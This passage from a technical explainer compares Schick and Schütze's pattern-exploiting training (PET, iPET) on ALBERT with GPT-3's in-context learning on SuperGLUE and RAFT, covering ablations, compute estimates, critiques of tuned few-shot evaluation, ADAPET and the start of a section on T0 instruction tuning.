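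The order matters because the tokens of a word depend on each other. Suppose "ble" has a probability of 0.30 in the second gap and "terri" has a probability of 0.05 in the first (these numbers are also invented). Once "ble" is filled in, the probability of "terri" rises to 0.90, so the score is 0.27. Predicting both tokens at once would give a score of only 0.015. On COPA, a model ensemble that filled in the most confident token first reached 90.0% accuracy, compared with 89.0% when it worked from left to right and 77.0% when it predicted all tokens at once. The difference was much smaller on WSC, where most answers have only one or two tokens.

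Filling gaps one by one takes a separate pass through the model for each token, which would be too slow to do for every possible answer at every training step. During training, PET therefore predicts all tokens in a single pass, although this makes the scores less accurate.

These scores do not add up to 1, which makes cross-entropy a poor training target. The model could reduce it by taking probability away from irrelevant words, without getting any better at telling the possible answers apart. Schick and Schütze used a hinge loss instead. If q̃(y | x) is the approximate score of the correct answer, each wrong answer y′ adds

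max(0, 1 − ln q̃(y | x) + ln q̃(y′ | x))

to the loss. This is zero once the two logarithms differ by at least 1, which means that the correct answer scores at least 2.7 times as high as the wrong one. Beyond that point, the pair has no further effect on the parameters.

WSC needed another change because it has no list of wrong answers. The model has to produce the noun itself, and the number of gaps could reveal which noun was correct. During training, Schick and Schütze therefore added up to three extra gaps, which the model had to fill with a padding symbol. Otherwise, PET needs a known set of possible answers. *Few-Shot Text Generation with Pattern-Exploiting Training* (2020), by the same researchers, describes a separate version for generating text.

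### The SuperGLUE experiment

Schick and Schütze chose ALBERT-xxlarge-v2, the masked language model with the best SuperGLUE results when trained on all the data. They could not reuse GPT-3's examples because GPT-3 was given different ones for nearly every question, so they shuffled each training set once and took the first 32 examples. For MultiRC and ReCoRD they took 32 questions, which provide more than 32 training examples because each question has several candidate answers. They published the selection as FewGLUE so that others could test their methods on the same examples.

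FewGLUE also contains up to 20,000 unlabelled examples per task, which are training examples with the labels removed. COPA has only 400 and WSC only 554, too few for iPET. CB's training set has only 250 examples, so Schick and Schütze added sentence pairs from MNLI, a much larger entailment dataset, to reach 20,000. They did the same for RTE.

The patterns are handwritten. BoolQ and MultiRC each have three patterns and two verbalizers, "yes" and "no" or "true" and "false", which makes six pairs and 18 models per task. The entailment tasks have four patterns, which differ only in punctuation and quotation marks. One of the three WiC patterns imitates a dictionary entry. It lists the first sentence as sense (1) (a) of the word, and the model labels the second sentence "b" for another example of the same sense or "2" for a new sense. ReCoRD, already in cloze form, has a single pattern and no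 distillation step.

Schick and Schütze took the training settings from their earlier paper and did not tune them on a development set. Everything ran on one graphics card with 11 GB of memory. Each model took about 45 minutes to train and 12 to 90 minutes to label the unlabelled text, and the final classifier took about 2.5 hours. For an entailment task with 12 models, the total is roughly 14 to 30 hours.

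### Results by task

The table gives the test scores, averaged where a task has two measures. The last column shows scores for an 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained on the full training sets.

| Task | GPT-3, 32 examples | PET | iPET | T5, all examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 76.4 | 79.1 | 81.2 | 91.2 |
| CB | 63.8 | 73.7 | 84.4 | 95.4 |
| COPA | 92.0 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 94.8 |
| RTE | 69.0 | 67.2 | 70.8 | 92.5 |
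| WiC | 49.4 | 50.7 | 49.3 | 76.9 |
| WSC | 80.1 | 88.4 | 88.4 | 93.8 |
| MultiRC | 53.0 | 56.5 | 52.9 | 75.7 |
| ReCoRD | 90.7 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 93.8 |
| Average | 71.8 | 74.0 | 75.4 | 89.3 |

PET's lead over GPT-3 comes entirely from CB and WSC, which have the smallest test sets, so it depends on a few dozen questions. On the other six tasks, both average 71.7. It is therefore fairer to say that PET matches GPT-3 than that it beats it. Both score far below the model trained on all the data.

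The small model's most reliable lead is on BoolQ, where PET beats GPT-3 by 2.7 points, or almost 90 of 3,245 questions, and iPET adds another two points. On MultiRC, PET got every candidate answer right for 36.4% of the questions, against 30.5% for GPT-3, but iPET lost most of this advantage. GPT-3 leads PET on COPA and RTE by about six questions each, which is too small a difference to mean much.

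Half of the CB score is an F1 that averages the three labels equally, however rare they are. PET's accuracy is 87.2% but its F1 is only 60.2. A model would get about this result if it had an F1 of 90 on both "implies" and "contradicts" but never got the rare label "neither" right. GPT-3's accuracy of 75.6% and F1 of 52.0 fit the same explanation. iPET raises accuracy by less than two points but F1 by almost 20, so its later generations probably learned to recognise "neither", and this improvement accounts for most of iPET's lead over PET.

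Both models did about as well as random guessing on WiC. The test set has 1,400 questions, so random guessing would often score a point or so above or below 50. The task is learnable, since Wang and colleagues got 69.5 from BERT with all 6,000 training examples. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports a few-shot score of only 58.5 for a model three times the size of GPT-3. For this task, the number of labelled examples seems to matter far more than the number of parameters.

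**ReCoRD** is GPT-3's clearest win. Fine-tuning on the 32 questions raised ALBERT's development-set score only from 85.1 to 86.3, and GPT-3 did no better with 32 examples than with one. Scores on this task depend mainly on how well the pretrained model already fills gaps in news stories, and the larger model does it better.

### Rewording and fine-tuning, separately and together

PET rewords the task and fine-tunes the model. To find out which of these matters, Schick and Schütze left out one at a time and tested ALBERT on the development sets of CB, RTE and MultiRC. In one test, ALBERT answered the cloze questions using all the patterns together, with no training on labelled examples. In the other, they fine-tuned it on the same 32 examples in the usual way, with numbered labels and no patterns. The first row of the table gives the scores for always choosing the same answer, which Wang and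 colleagues measured on the test sets.

| Method | CB | RTE | MultiRC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer every time | 35.1 | 50.3 | 30.7 | 38.7 |
| ALBERT, patterns without fine-tuning | 28.3 | 55.0 | 32.1 | 38.5 |
| ALBERT, fine-tuning without patterns | 51.6 | 50.2 | 27.1 | 43.0 |
| ALBERT, both (PET) | 72.3 | 69.8 | 57.6 | 66.6 |
| GPT-3, 32 examples in the prompt | 69.7 | 72.9 | 53.7 | 65.4 |

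Rewording the tasks alone did not close the gap to GPT-3, since it scored no better on average than always giving the same answer. Fine-tuning alone scored about four points above that baseline, and all of its gain came from the CB task. PET, which combines the two, scored 66.6, nearly 24 points more than the roughly 43 expected if their effects simply added up.

A likely explanation is that the pretrained model's scores contain useful information about the answer but also a strong bias towards certain words. "Yes" may fit most gaps better than "no", whatever the sentences mean. On MultiRC, the untuned model had an F1 of 60.3 and got all the answers right for only 3.9% of the questions, which is close to what it would get by marking every answer as true. Fine-tuning on 32 examples can correct such a bias and strengthen the useful signal. Without patterns, the model has to learn what the labels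 mean from the same 32 examples, and on RTE it failed to do so.

The untuned model does much better on the tasks where it has to fill in a phrase from the text. It averages 72.5 on COPA, WSC and ReCoRD, and PET raises this to 87.1. COPA's pattern gives the two options and then a sentence such as "My body cast a shadow over the grass, because ___." This is ordinary text, which a model pretrained to fill gaps can often complete sensibly. Judging whether one sentence implies another by putting "yes" or "no" between them is more artificial. Rewording alone therefore works better when the reworded task closely resembles pretraining, which makes CB, RTE and MultiRC hard cases.

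### The choice of wording

GPT-3 used one wording per task, so Schick and Schütze could give ALBERT the same one. With GPT-3's wordings, PET's average on the three tasks fell from 66.6 to 63.1. RTE rose from 69.8 to 71.8, but MultiRC fell from 57.6 to 46.9. The wordings all mean more or less the same thing, so no one could have predicted these differences by reading them.

Combining all the patterns gave 68.3, better than either set alone. RTE rose to 74.7 and MultiRC to 58.4, so the bad MultiRC wording did no harm when combined with good ones. The main practical advantage of PET's ensemble is that someone with 32 examples can write several wordings without knowing which is best. The ensemble also gives ALBERT an advantage over GPT-3, because Brown and colleagues did not combine predictions from several wordings in their SuperGLUE test.

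### What the unlabelled text contributes

PET used thousands of unlabelled examples and GPT-3 used none, which might explain PET's result. To check this, Schick and Schütze skipped the distillation step and let the fine-tuned models answer the test questions together. The average on CB, RTE and MultiRC rose from 66.6 to 68.0, and adding GPT-3's wordings raised it to 70.4.

Without distillation, the average rose only because CB's F1 went from 59.4 to 76.2, and on such a small development set that gain may depend on a few cases of the rare label. Accuracy fell by about one point on CB and by more than three on RTE, while MultiRC stayed the same. COPA fell by five points. Even so, PET still performs at about GPT-3's level without any unlabelled text.

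The ensemble is much larger than the single classifier, however. The 12 models for an entailment task have 2.7 billion parameters in total, and the 18 for BoolQ have 4.0 billion. These ensembles are 1/65 and 1/44 the size of GPT-3, while the single classifier is 1/785. Every model in an ensemble has to process every question, but the models can run one at a time, so they need no more memory than a single model. Unlabelled text allows PET to replace the ensemble with one small model. This distillation also makes the outcome more predictable. When Schick and Schütze ran iPET three times, the individual models' scores varied, but the final classifiers' scores were almost identical.

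### The same examples in the prompt or in training

Comparing PET directly with in-context learning requires using the same model and the same examples for both. ALBERT accepts only 512 tokens, too few for 32 examples, so Schick and Schütze used XLNet for this comparison, a 2019 language model that can handle longer inputs.

With the examples in its prompt, XLNet scored 49.5 on RTE, which is chance level, and 47.0 on CB. With PET, it scored 60.4 on RTE and 85.9 on CB. There is no result for in-context learning on MultiRC, where 32 examples would have taken more than 10,000 tokens.

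This is the paper's best evidence that the way a model uses its examples matters, because the pretrained model stays the same. XLNet's in-context scores are also almost the same as those of the 350-million-parameter GPT-3, which got 48.4 on RTE and 49.7 on CB. Small models apparently gain a great deal from training on the same examples that help them little in a prompt. Schick and Schütze had no access to GPT-3, so they could not test how much a very large model would gain from PET.

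### ALBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2

PET also works with other models, but not equally well. The next table compares three models without distillation, using GPT-3's wording for CB and RTE and Schick and Schütze's own for MultiRC. The lower rows give GPT-3's in-context scores on the same tasks.

| Model | Parameters | Method | CB | RTE | MultiRC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 223 million | PET | 83.1 | 74.7 | 57.6 | 71.8 |
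| RoBERTa | 355 million | PET | 81.6 | 62.8 | 46.7 | 63.7 |
| GPT-2 | 345 million | PET | 73.5 | 47.7 | 34.9 | 52.0 |
| GPT-3 | 350 million | In-context | 49.7 | 48.4 | 33.9 | 44.0 |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | In-context | 56.1 | 60.6 | 47.2 | 54.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | In-context | 69.7 | 72.9 | 53.7 | 65.4 |

RoBERTa has more parameters than ALBERT but scores eight points lower. This puts it behind the largest GPT-3, though well ahead of the 13-billion-parameter version. If Schick and Schütze had chosen RoBERTa, they would have reported a small model that comes close to GPT-3 instead of matching it, which would still have been a remarkable result. ALBERT's advantage may come from its shared layers, which let it do more computation per parameter.

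GPT-2 is OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-3 and, like it, predicts text only from left to right. In the table, GPT-2 with PET is far better than the GPT-3 model of the same size on CB, but hardly better on MultiRC and no better on RTE, where both are at chance. Fine-tuning therefore gave this left-to-right model little or no benefit on MultiRC and RTE, even though it had the same wording and number of examples as ALBERT.

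The most obvious possible cause is that GPT-2 reads in only one direction, which Brown and colleagues also suspected when GPT-3 did badly on such tasks. But GPT-2 was also pretrained on different text, so Schick and Schütze did not claim to have isolated the cause. They were more certain that GPT-2 is also at a disadvantage because it cannot use the entailment pattern that puts "yes" or "no" between the two sentences.

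### Three different sets of 32 examples

All the results so far depend on one random choice of 32 examples per task. Schick and Schütze drew two more sets and repeated the experiment on CB, RTE and MultiRC, without distillation.

| Training examples | CB | RTE | MultiRC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FewGLUE | 80.1 | 66.4 | 57.6 | 68.0 |
| Second set | 69.8 | 61.4 | 58.6 | 63.2 |
| Third set | 85.8 | 61.4 | 55.5 | 67.6 |

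The three averages have a mean of 66.3, close to GPT-3's 65.4, but they span almost five points, more than twice PET's lead on the full benchmark. PET scores highest with FewGLUE, and with the second set it would have been slightly behind GPT-3 on these tasks. Most of the variation comes from CB's F1, which ranges from 57.4 to 84.0. The difference on RTE is more worrying, because PET is 11.5 points behind GPT-3 with either of the new sets.

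Brown and colleagues told Schick and Schütze that the choice of examples made little difference to GPT-3. Schick and Schütze suspect that this is because GPT-3 learns less from its examples. PET's sensitivity is still a real drawback for someone who has only 32 labelled examples, because they have no spare labels to test whether those examples are good ones.

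## Whether the comparison with GPT-3 was fair

PET and GPT-3 reached similar scores with 32 examples per task, but they differed in more than size. PET updates ALBERT's parameters, while GPT-3's stay fixed. ALBERT also does more computation than its parameter count suggests. For both PET and GPT-3, researchers chose the wordings and settings, perhaps using far more than 32 labelled examples.

### ALBERT's size in parameters and in computation

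The factor of 785 compares stored parameters. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALBERT*, kept that number low by using one layer's parameters again and again. How much work this saves follows from the make-up of a layer. Attention takes four square matrices with H² parameters each, where H is the model's width. The feed-forward part of the layer expands each token's vector to four times the width and shrinks it again, which takes two matrices of 4H² parameters. Apart from a few small terms, a layer therefore has

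4H² + 8H² = 12H² parameters.

ALBERT-xxlarge has a width of 4,096, so its layer has 12 × 4,096², or about 201 million parameters. That is nine tenths of the whole model. Every token passes through this layer 12 times, which takes as much computation as 12 separate layers of the same size:

12 × 12 × 4,096² ≈ 2.4 billion parameters.

By the 2N rule, ALBERT needs about 4.8 billion FLOPs per token and GPT-3 about 349 billion. GPT-3 therefore uses about 72 times as much computation per token, although it has 785 times as many parameters. Hugging Face notes on ALBERT's model page that repeating the layers saves memory but requires about as much computation as an ordinary model of the same depth.

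Much of ALBERT's accuracy comes from passing the text through its shared layer repeatedly. Lan and colleagues trained versions of a smaller ALBERT that all had 18 million parameters but made different numbers of passes. The average over five language benchmarks was 52.9 with one pass, 71.2 with three and 81.5 with twelve, though the deeper versions also had more training because each started from the parameters of a shallower one. Sharing parameters between layers lowers accuracy only slightly. In another test, a 12-layer model with separate layers had 89 million parameters and averaged 81.6, while its shared counterpart had 12 million and averaged 80.1. ALBERT is better described as a medium-sized model that takes up little memory than as a small one.

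Training compute changes the picture even more. Lan and colleagues give no total in FLOPs, so what follows is an estimate from the 6ND rule, with N set to 2.4 billion. Each of their training steps covered 4,096 sequences of up to 512 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. Most models in their paper trained for 125,000 steps and the best single ones for 1 to 1.5 million. But PET used the second version of ALBERT-xxlarge, which Google Research (2019) trained for 3 million steps. If the batch size and sequence length stayed the same, the model processed 6.3 trillion tokens, and its training took

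6 × 2.4 billion × 6.3 trillion ≈ 9.1 × 10²² FLOPs.

| Measure | ALBERT-xxlarge-v2 | GPT-3 | GPT-3 relative to ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored parameters | 223 million | 175 billion | 785 times |
| Parameters, counted at every pass | 2.4 billion | 175 billion | 72 times |
| Inference compute per token (FLOPs) | 4.8 × 10⁹ | 3.5 × 10¹¹ | 72 times |
| Tokens processed in training | 6.3 trillion | 0.3 trillion | 1/21 |
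| Training compute (FLOPs) | 9.1 × 10²² | 3.1 × 10²³ | 3.4 times |

The estimate of ALBERT's training compute is probably somewhat high, since a few sequences were shorter than 512 tokens and the 12-layer model started from a 6-layer one. Even at 1.5 million steps, ALBERT would have used a seventh of GPT-3's training compute.

PET beat the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 by 18 points, but ALBERT was trained with about 140 times as much compute, which undermines that comparison. The GPT-3 model closest to ALBERT in compute per token has 2.7 billion parameters and averaged 64.3 on the development sets, about ten points below PET's 74.1. In training compute, ALBERT falls between the 13-billion-parameter model, which averaged 66.9, and the largest, which averaged 73.2. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute between those two, a GPT-3 model with ALBERT's training compute would average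 about 70, still about four points below PET.

Schick and Schütze also call their models "greener" because they have so few parameters. But pretraining ALBERT took roughly a third as much compute as pretraining GPT-3, not a thousandth. Someone who downloads ALBERT needs little additional compute, since fine-tuning 18 copies for PET takes at most 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, less than a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining.

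Without distillation, the saving in computation at inference is smaller. The 18 copies used for BoolQ have only about 4 billion parameters in total, but together they need as much computation per token as a 43-billion-parameter model, a quarter of what GPT-3 needs. The single distilled classifier needs 1/72 as much as GPT-3.

RoBERTa is stronger evidence than ALBERT that a model can approach GPT-3's performance with far less compute. It took about 1/73 of GPT-3's training compute, yet with PET it came within two points of the largest GPT-3 on CB, RTE and MultiRC. It was also nine points ahead of the 13-billion-parameter version, which had five times RoBERTa's training compute. ALBERT scored eight points higher than RoBERTa despite having fewer parameters, but this is much less surprising given that it had about 20 times the training compute.

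### Fine-tuning and in-context learning at equal size

The comparison between PET and GPT-3 also mixes a difference in method with a difference in size. Many later studies had the same flaw. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) point out in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* that most of them compared GPT-3 using in-context learning with fine-tuned models like RoBERTa, and concluded that fine-tuned models perform worse on unfamiliar data.

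To separate the two, they used OPT, a family of left-to-right models from Meta, all trained on the same text. They gave models of seven sizes, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, 16 examples each, either in the prompt or as training data for pattern-based fine-tuning, which works like PET with a single pattern. They repeated this with ten different sets of examples. The tasks were entailment, using RTE and the larger MNLI dataset, and recognising paraphrases. Most models did no better at recognising paraphrases than if they had always given the more common answer.

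They also tested the entailment models on HANS, a dataset designed to detect whether a model judges entailment by looking for shared words. Its sentence pairs share nearly all their words, whether or not one implies the other. For example, "Mia was thanked by Tom" does not imply "Mia thanked Tom", but a model relying on shared words will answer that it does.

On ordinary test questions, the two methods did about equally well when the models were the same size. This result is less favourable to fine-tuning than Schick and Schütze's experiment with XLNet, in which PET was well ahead. In that experiment, PET had twice as many examples and used several patterns. XLNet was also pretrained to use context on both sides of a word, while OPT uses only the words that come before it.

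On HANS, the result depended on model size. After training on RTE, the fine-tuned models with up to 2.7 billion parameters were at most three points ahead of in-context learning with the same models. At 6.7 and 13 billion, fine-tuning led by 12 and 11 points, but at 30 billion, in-context learning was two points ahead. Fine-tuning with 6.7 billion parameters did slightly better than in-context learning with 30 billion, so it made up for a factor of about 4.5 in size. It did not make up for a much larger difference, since the fine-tuned model with 125 million parameters was 11 points behind in-context learning with 30 billion.

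Mosbach and colleagues found a similar pattern with Pythia, another family of left-to-right models, where fine-tuning led by eight points at 6.9 billion parameters and six at 12 billion. More training examples improved the larger fine-tuned models further, whereas a prompt can hold only a limited number of examples. They lacked the resources to run a model of GPT-3's size, so it is still unclear how much fine-tuning on 32 examples would have raised GPT-3's score.

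Fine-tuning alone therefore probably doesn't explain PET's result. If it were enough, a small fine-tuned OPT model should also have caught up with a large one. ALBERT had other advantages, including far more training per parameter and the ability to use context on both sides of a word.

### Prompting a two-way model without fine-tuning

The reading direction also bears on whether only GPT-style models can learn from a prompt. Patel, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Bidirectional Language Models Are Also Few-Shot Learners*, tested this with mT5, a Google model with 3.7 billion parameters that was pretrained to fill short gaps in text from many languages. Its main difficulty is producing long outputs. Because of its pretraining, it tends to stop after the first few words when asked for a whole translation.

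The solution is to prompt the model repeatedly. The prompt contains two translated sentences, then a new sentence and a gap. The model fills the gap, and the program keeps only the first word and adds it to the prompt. This repeats until the model produces a stop symbol. Without changing any parameters, the method raised the English-to-Russian score from 1.9 to 20.1 on a scale that measures overlap with a reference translation.

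Over 182 pairs of languages, mT5 averaged 12.3 with two examples. XGLM, a left-to-right multilingual model with 7.5 billion parameters, averaged 12.2 with 32 examples, and the version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters averaged 5.0. This GPT-3 model was almost useless in languages such as Tamil and Hindi, so its low average probably has more to do with training text than with reading direction. The comparison with the largest GPT-3 covers only English and French. Both models worked from example translations they had produced themselves, and mT5 scored 29.8 into French and 31.4 into English, against 30.0 and 31.8 for GPT-3. mT5 nearly matched a model 47 times its size, but it chose each translation from 16 attempts with different prompts.

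The method is slow, because a 14-word translation takes 14 runs of the model. Patel and colleagues also concede that mT5, XGLM and GPT-3 differ in architecture, training text and settings, so they cannot credit the result to reading direction alone. They did not test models like BERT and ALBERT, which cannot easily generate text and cannot take in a long prompt. Still, their result shows that a model does not have to read from left to right to learn from examples in its prompt. PET's two-way model gave it an advantage on some tasks, but the designers of GPT-3 could have chosen a two-way model too. Brown and colleagues themselves named a two-way model of GPT-3's size as a promising direction.

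### Extra labels used to choose prompts and settings

Suppose a researcher has 32 labelled examples, tries ten wordings on another thousand and reports the best result. The model has learned from 32 examples, but the whole procedure has used 1,032. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argue that much few-shot research works this way, and they call it tuned few-shot learning. In what they call true few-shot learning, the researcher uses only the few examples to choose the wording, the training settings and everything else.

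Perez and colleagues direct this criticism at both sides of the comparison. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings and numbers of examples on validation data. Schick and Schütze said that they had tuned nothing on a development set. Perez and colleagues doubt that anyone could have designed such an elaborate method without checking it on labelled data, but they offer no direct evidence. The choice of model is a clearer case, since Schick and Schütze picked ALBERT because it did best on SuperGLUE with the full training sets. Perez and colleagues would count those examples as data the method used.

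To measure what tuning is worth, they took nine GPT-type models with between 82 million and 175 billion parameters and asked them for facts such as a person's birthplace. There were 41 kinds of fact, with an average of 12 candidate prompts each and five labelled examples. They chose between the prompts in two ways:

- **Cross-validation.** Put four of the five examples in the prompt, see how much probability the model gives to the correct answer for the fifth, and repeat this with each example left out in turn.
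- **Minimum description length.** Have the model predict each example from the ones before it, and prefer the prompt that makes these predictions most accurate.

Both methods picked prompts that were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best one. They beat a random choice, but closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, against 9% for guessing. In about one case in 20, it chose a prompt around 40 points worse than average. Neither more computation nor up to 40 examples (tested on the smaller models) made the choice reliably better. Results on RTE, CB and WiC were similar, although there were only three or four prompts to choose from.

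GPT-3's published scores therefore probably benefited from tuning too, and a strict comparison would lower them as well as PET's.

### ADAPET under the stricter rules

The same question arises for ADAPET, a successor to PET that seemed to improve on it with less data. In *Improving and Simplifying Pattern Exploiting Training*, Tam, Menon and colleagues (2021) kept ALBERT and the 32 examples but dropped the unlabelled text and the ensemble. To compensate, they drew more training signal from each labelled example in two ways.

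PET applies the softmax only to the words that stand for labels, and ADAPET applies it to all words. If q(y) is the resulting probability of the word for label y, and y* is the correct label, the loss is

−ln q(y*) − Σ ln(1 − q(y)),

where the sum runs over the wrong labels. Suppose ALBERT fills the gap in Mia's pair with "no" with probability 0.30, "yes" with 0.10, "maybe" with 0.05 and some other word with 0.55 (these numbers are invented). PET rescales the first three and sees a probability of 0.67 for "no", which gives a loss of 0.41. ADAPET's loss is 1.20 + 0.11 + 0.05 = 1.36, so training also pushes the model away from words that are not answers at all.

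The other change reverses the task. The program fills in an answer, hides random words in the input and has the model recover them. Given "Mia likes pie? No, Mia ___ pie", the model should predict "hates". If the program fills in the wrong answer, "Yes", training lowers the probability of "hates". This change matters most. When Tam and colleagues left it out in a shorter training run, accuracy fell from 75.1 to 64.3 on RTE and from 91.1 to 75.0 on CB.

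ADAPET averaged 76.0 on the SuperGLUE test sets, slightly ahead of iPET's 75.4. But Tam and colleagues used the full development sets to decide when to stop training and how many words to hide. They defended this by saying that PET's developers had presumably done the same to choose the settings ADAPET reused.

Perez and colleagues repeated the experiment with all 16 combinations of four stopping points and four hiding rates, and with four sets of 32 examples. They used the first prompt for each task, to avoid wordings that someone had already tuned. The table gives average scores on the development sets, with published scores for the other methods.

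| Method | SuperGLUE average |
|---|---|
| ADAPET, best settings according to the development set | 77.2 |
| ADAPET, average over all 16 settings | 73.9 |
| ADAPET, settings chosen by minimum description length | 73.4 |
| ADAPET, settings chosen by cross-validation | 73.0 |
| ADAPET, worst settings | 69.4 |
| iPET | 76.8 |
| PET | 74.1 |
| GPT-3 | 73.2 |

Without the development set, ADAPET lost 2 to 10% depending on the task and fell behind PET and iPET. Choosing at random would have worked slightly better than either selection method. ADAPET's apparent progress over PET therefore came mostly from tuning.

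Hidden tuning is a poor explanation for how ADAPET, with 223 million parameters, matched GPT-3. With strictly chosen settings, ADAPET still averaged 73.0 to 73.4, the same as GPT-3, whose prompts were tuned. The averages vary by two or three points between sets of examples, so these scores are no evidence that ADAPET is better. The only tuning left in the retest is the choice of ALBERT.

### Combining prompts instead of choosing one

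PET does not need to find the best prompt, because it combines several. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, Schick and Schütze (2021) replied to Perez and colleagues by testing how well this works. They considered SuperGLUE too unlike practical work, so they used three other datasets: news articles sorted by topic, Yelp reviews rated from one to five stars, and Yahoo questions sorted by subject. They trained on 10 or 100 labelled examples, with five different training sets for each size, and wrote 23 patterns per task. Some patterns added only a gap, some added punctuation, some added a prompt of up to about three words, and some added a full question followed by "Answer:".

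PET with all 23 patterns beat even the best single pattern on every task, and finding that best pattern would have required extra labels. Four patterns were enough to come close, so a simple rule for someone with very few examples is to write about four and use them all.

They then took three good patterns and added deliberately useless ones, made of random tokens with random words as labels. Accuracy hardly changed, even when more than half the patterns were noise. This is probably partly because PET weights each pattern by its accuracy on the labelled examples before fine-tuning, which should be low for random patterns.

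The training settings were less of a problem than ADAPET's results suggest. Only the learning rate made a large difference, and two commonly used values worked best on all three datasets. PET also did not depend on real unlabelled text. When Schick and Schütze replaced it with thousands of imitation examples generated by GPT-2, PET's accuracy stayed within a point of its accuracy with real text.

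These experiments are a better answer to the criticism of prompt selection than to the criticism of tuning in general. The advice drawn from them relies on labelled test data from three datasets, and Perez and colleagues classify settings carried over from other datasets separately from true few-shot learning. But anyone with a new task can use the same advice, so the distinction matters more for comparing methods than for applying them.

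### PET and GPT-3 on the RAFT benchmark

Schick and Schütze next applied their advice to RAFT, a benchmark of 11 practical classification tasks. Each task has 50 labelled examples and no development set, and the organisers withhold the test labels, so there is nothing to tune on. PET again used ALBERT, with four pattern-verbalizer pairs per task, all in question form. Each task's score is the F1 averaged over its labels, and the human scores come from non-experts.

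| Task | GPT-3 | PET | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences about harmful drug effects | 68.6 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
| Bank customers' queries, 77 categories | 29.9 | 59.3 | 60.7 |
| Risks in research impact statements | 67.9 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| Reading level of English texts | 43.1 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| Court decisions that overrule earlier ones | 93.7 | 90.8 | 91.7 |
| Types of semiconductor organisation | 76.9 | 81.6 | 90.8 |
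| Studies to include in a review | 51.6 | 49.3 | 46.8 |
| Papers on AI safety | 65.6 | 63.8 | 60.9 |
| Unfair terms of service | 57.4 | 57.6 | 62.7 |
| Hateful tweets | 52.6 | 48.3 | 72.2 |
| Complaints on Twitter | 82.1 | 82.4 | 89.7 |
| Average | 62.7 | 69.6 | 73.5 |

PET's lead of almost seven points comes entirely from the first four tasks. On the other seven, GPT-3 is ahead by just under a point on average. This is a better result for PET than SuperGLUE was, because it does not depend on a few dozen questions in two small test sets, but it is just as uneven across tasks.

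The banking task shows how much work can go into a good result. It has 77 categories but only 50 examples, so at least 27 categories have no example. Schick and Schütze turned the task into yes/no questions about whether a query belongs to a given category, trained one generation of models on these questions, and used the models' most confident answers to find two examples for every category. They could not check whether any of this helped. On other tasks, they relied on two warning signs that need no extra labels: a model that gets less than half of its own training examples right, and a model that gives every input the same answer. Because of these signs, they trained for longer on two tasks.

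PET had one advantage that looks questionable, because its final classifier trained on the texts it had to classify, though without their correct labels. RAFT's unlabelled examples are the test questions, and the rules allow training on them. This advantage probably accounts for only a small part of PET's lead, given how well the imitation text from GPT-2 worked on other datasets.

### Whether models use the meaning of a prompt

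Schick and Schütze argue that PET works because the reworded task includes a description of what to do, so the model learns more from a few examples. Le Scao and Rush found support for this in 2021 by fine-tuning a model with and without prompts on growing numbers of examples. A prompt often helped as much as hundreds of additional examples. Perez and colleagues object that prompts may look this effective partly because researchers use many examples to choose them.

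Two other studies from 2021 suggest that the content of the prompt matters little once a model is fine-tuned. According to Mosbach and colleagues, Webson and Pavlick found that models still do well after fine-tuning with misleading patterns. For Mia's pair, such a pattern might ask whether the two sentences are in the same language. Logan and colleagues found that handwritten instructions offered little advantage over a null prompt, which adds only a gap to the input.

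Schick and Schütze found the opposite with their 23 patterns. Null prompts did worst on all three datasets, punctuation did slightly better, short prompts came next, and full questions did best. This order held with few exceptions for BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT in two sizes each. Lucky choices of pattern cannot explain the result, because Schick and Schütze compared each group's average, not its best pattern.

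The kind of task may explain part of the disagreement. Both sceptical studies used tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, many of which require a yes or no about two pieces of text. The words "yes" and "no" already convey much of the task. PET's own entailment patterns are little more than punctuation around a gap, yet PET scored 20 points above chance on RTE. Mosbach and colleagues added only a question mark to each example, with "Yes" and "No" as the answers, and this worked better than fine-tuning with a new output layer. A star rating or a news topic is harder to guess from a bare gap, so a question can add more.

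The experiment with random patterns is consistent with this but cannot settle it. When every pattern was random, PET did much worse in every case except the news articles with 100 training examples. But Schick and Schütze also replaced the label words with random ones, so either change could have caused the drop.

There is good evidence that PET benefits from a familiar format and from label words that the model already associates with the right answers. There is much weaker evidence that a small model follows an instruction as a person would. This matters less for PET than for in-context learning, because fine-tuning can correct a misunderstood prompt. Mosbach and colleagues found that without fine-tuning, performance on unfamiliar data depended heavily on the choice of pattern and label words.

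## Training on many reworded tasks in advance

PET needs labelled examples of every new task and has to fine-tune its models again each time. In 2021 two research groups tried fine-tuning once, in advance. Each group reworded dozens of existing datasets as prompts, trained one model on them and tested it on a kind of task left out of the training. The model received an instruction but no examples, and its parameters stayed fixed. Researchers call this method instruction tuning. It uses far more labels than PET, because the model trains on millions of labelled examples of other tasks, but the person with the new task needs no labelled examples.

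The method came from a theory about why large language models can do unfamiliar tasks. Some web pages, such as forum threads and lists of trivia, contain questions followed by answers. A model that learns to predict these pages also gets some training in question answering, and a very large model may learn enough from them without deliberate training. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* describes an attempt to provide the same training deliberately, so that a smaller model could also do unfamiliar tasks.

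### T0 and the tasks left out of its training

The model was T0, from an open research project called BigScience. It started as the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, an encoder-decoder model. Half of the parameters process the input, using context on both sides of each word, and the other half produce the answer token by token. Google had pretrained T5 to fill gaps in a trillion tokens of web text, then trained it to predict the next token on another 100 billion tokens.

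BigScience asked the research community for prompts, and 36 people contributed. A prompt had to make sense to a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task, but otherwise the writers could be inventive. In one prompt for a dataset of duplicate Quora questions, a site administrator asks whether it is all right to merge two posts. Other prompts reverse a task, so that the model has to write a question that fits a given answer.

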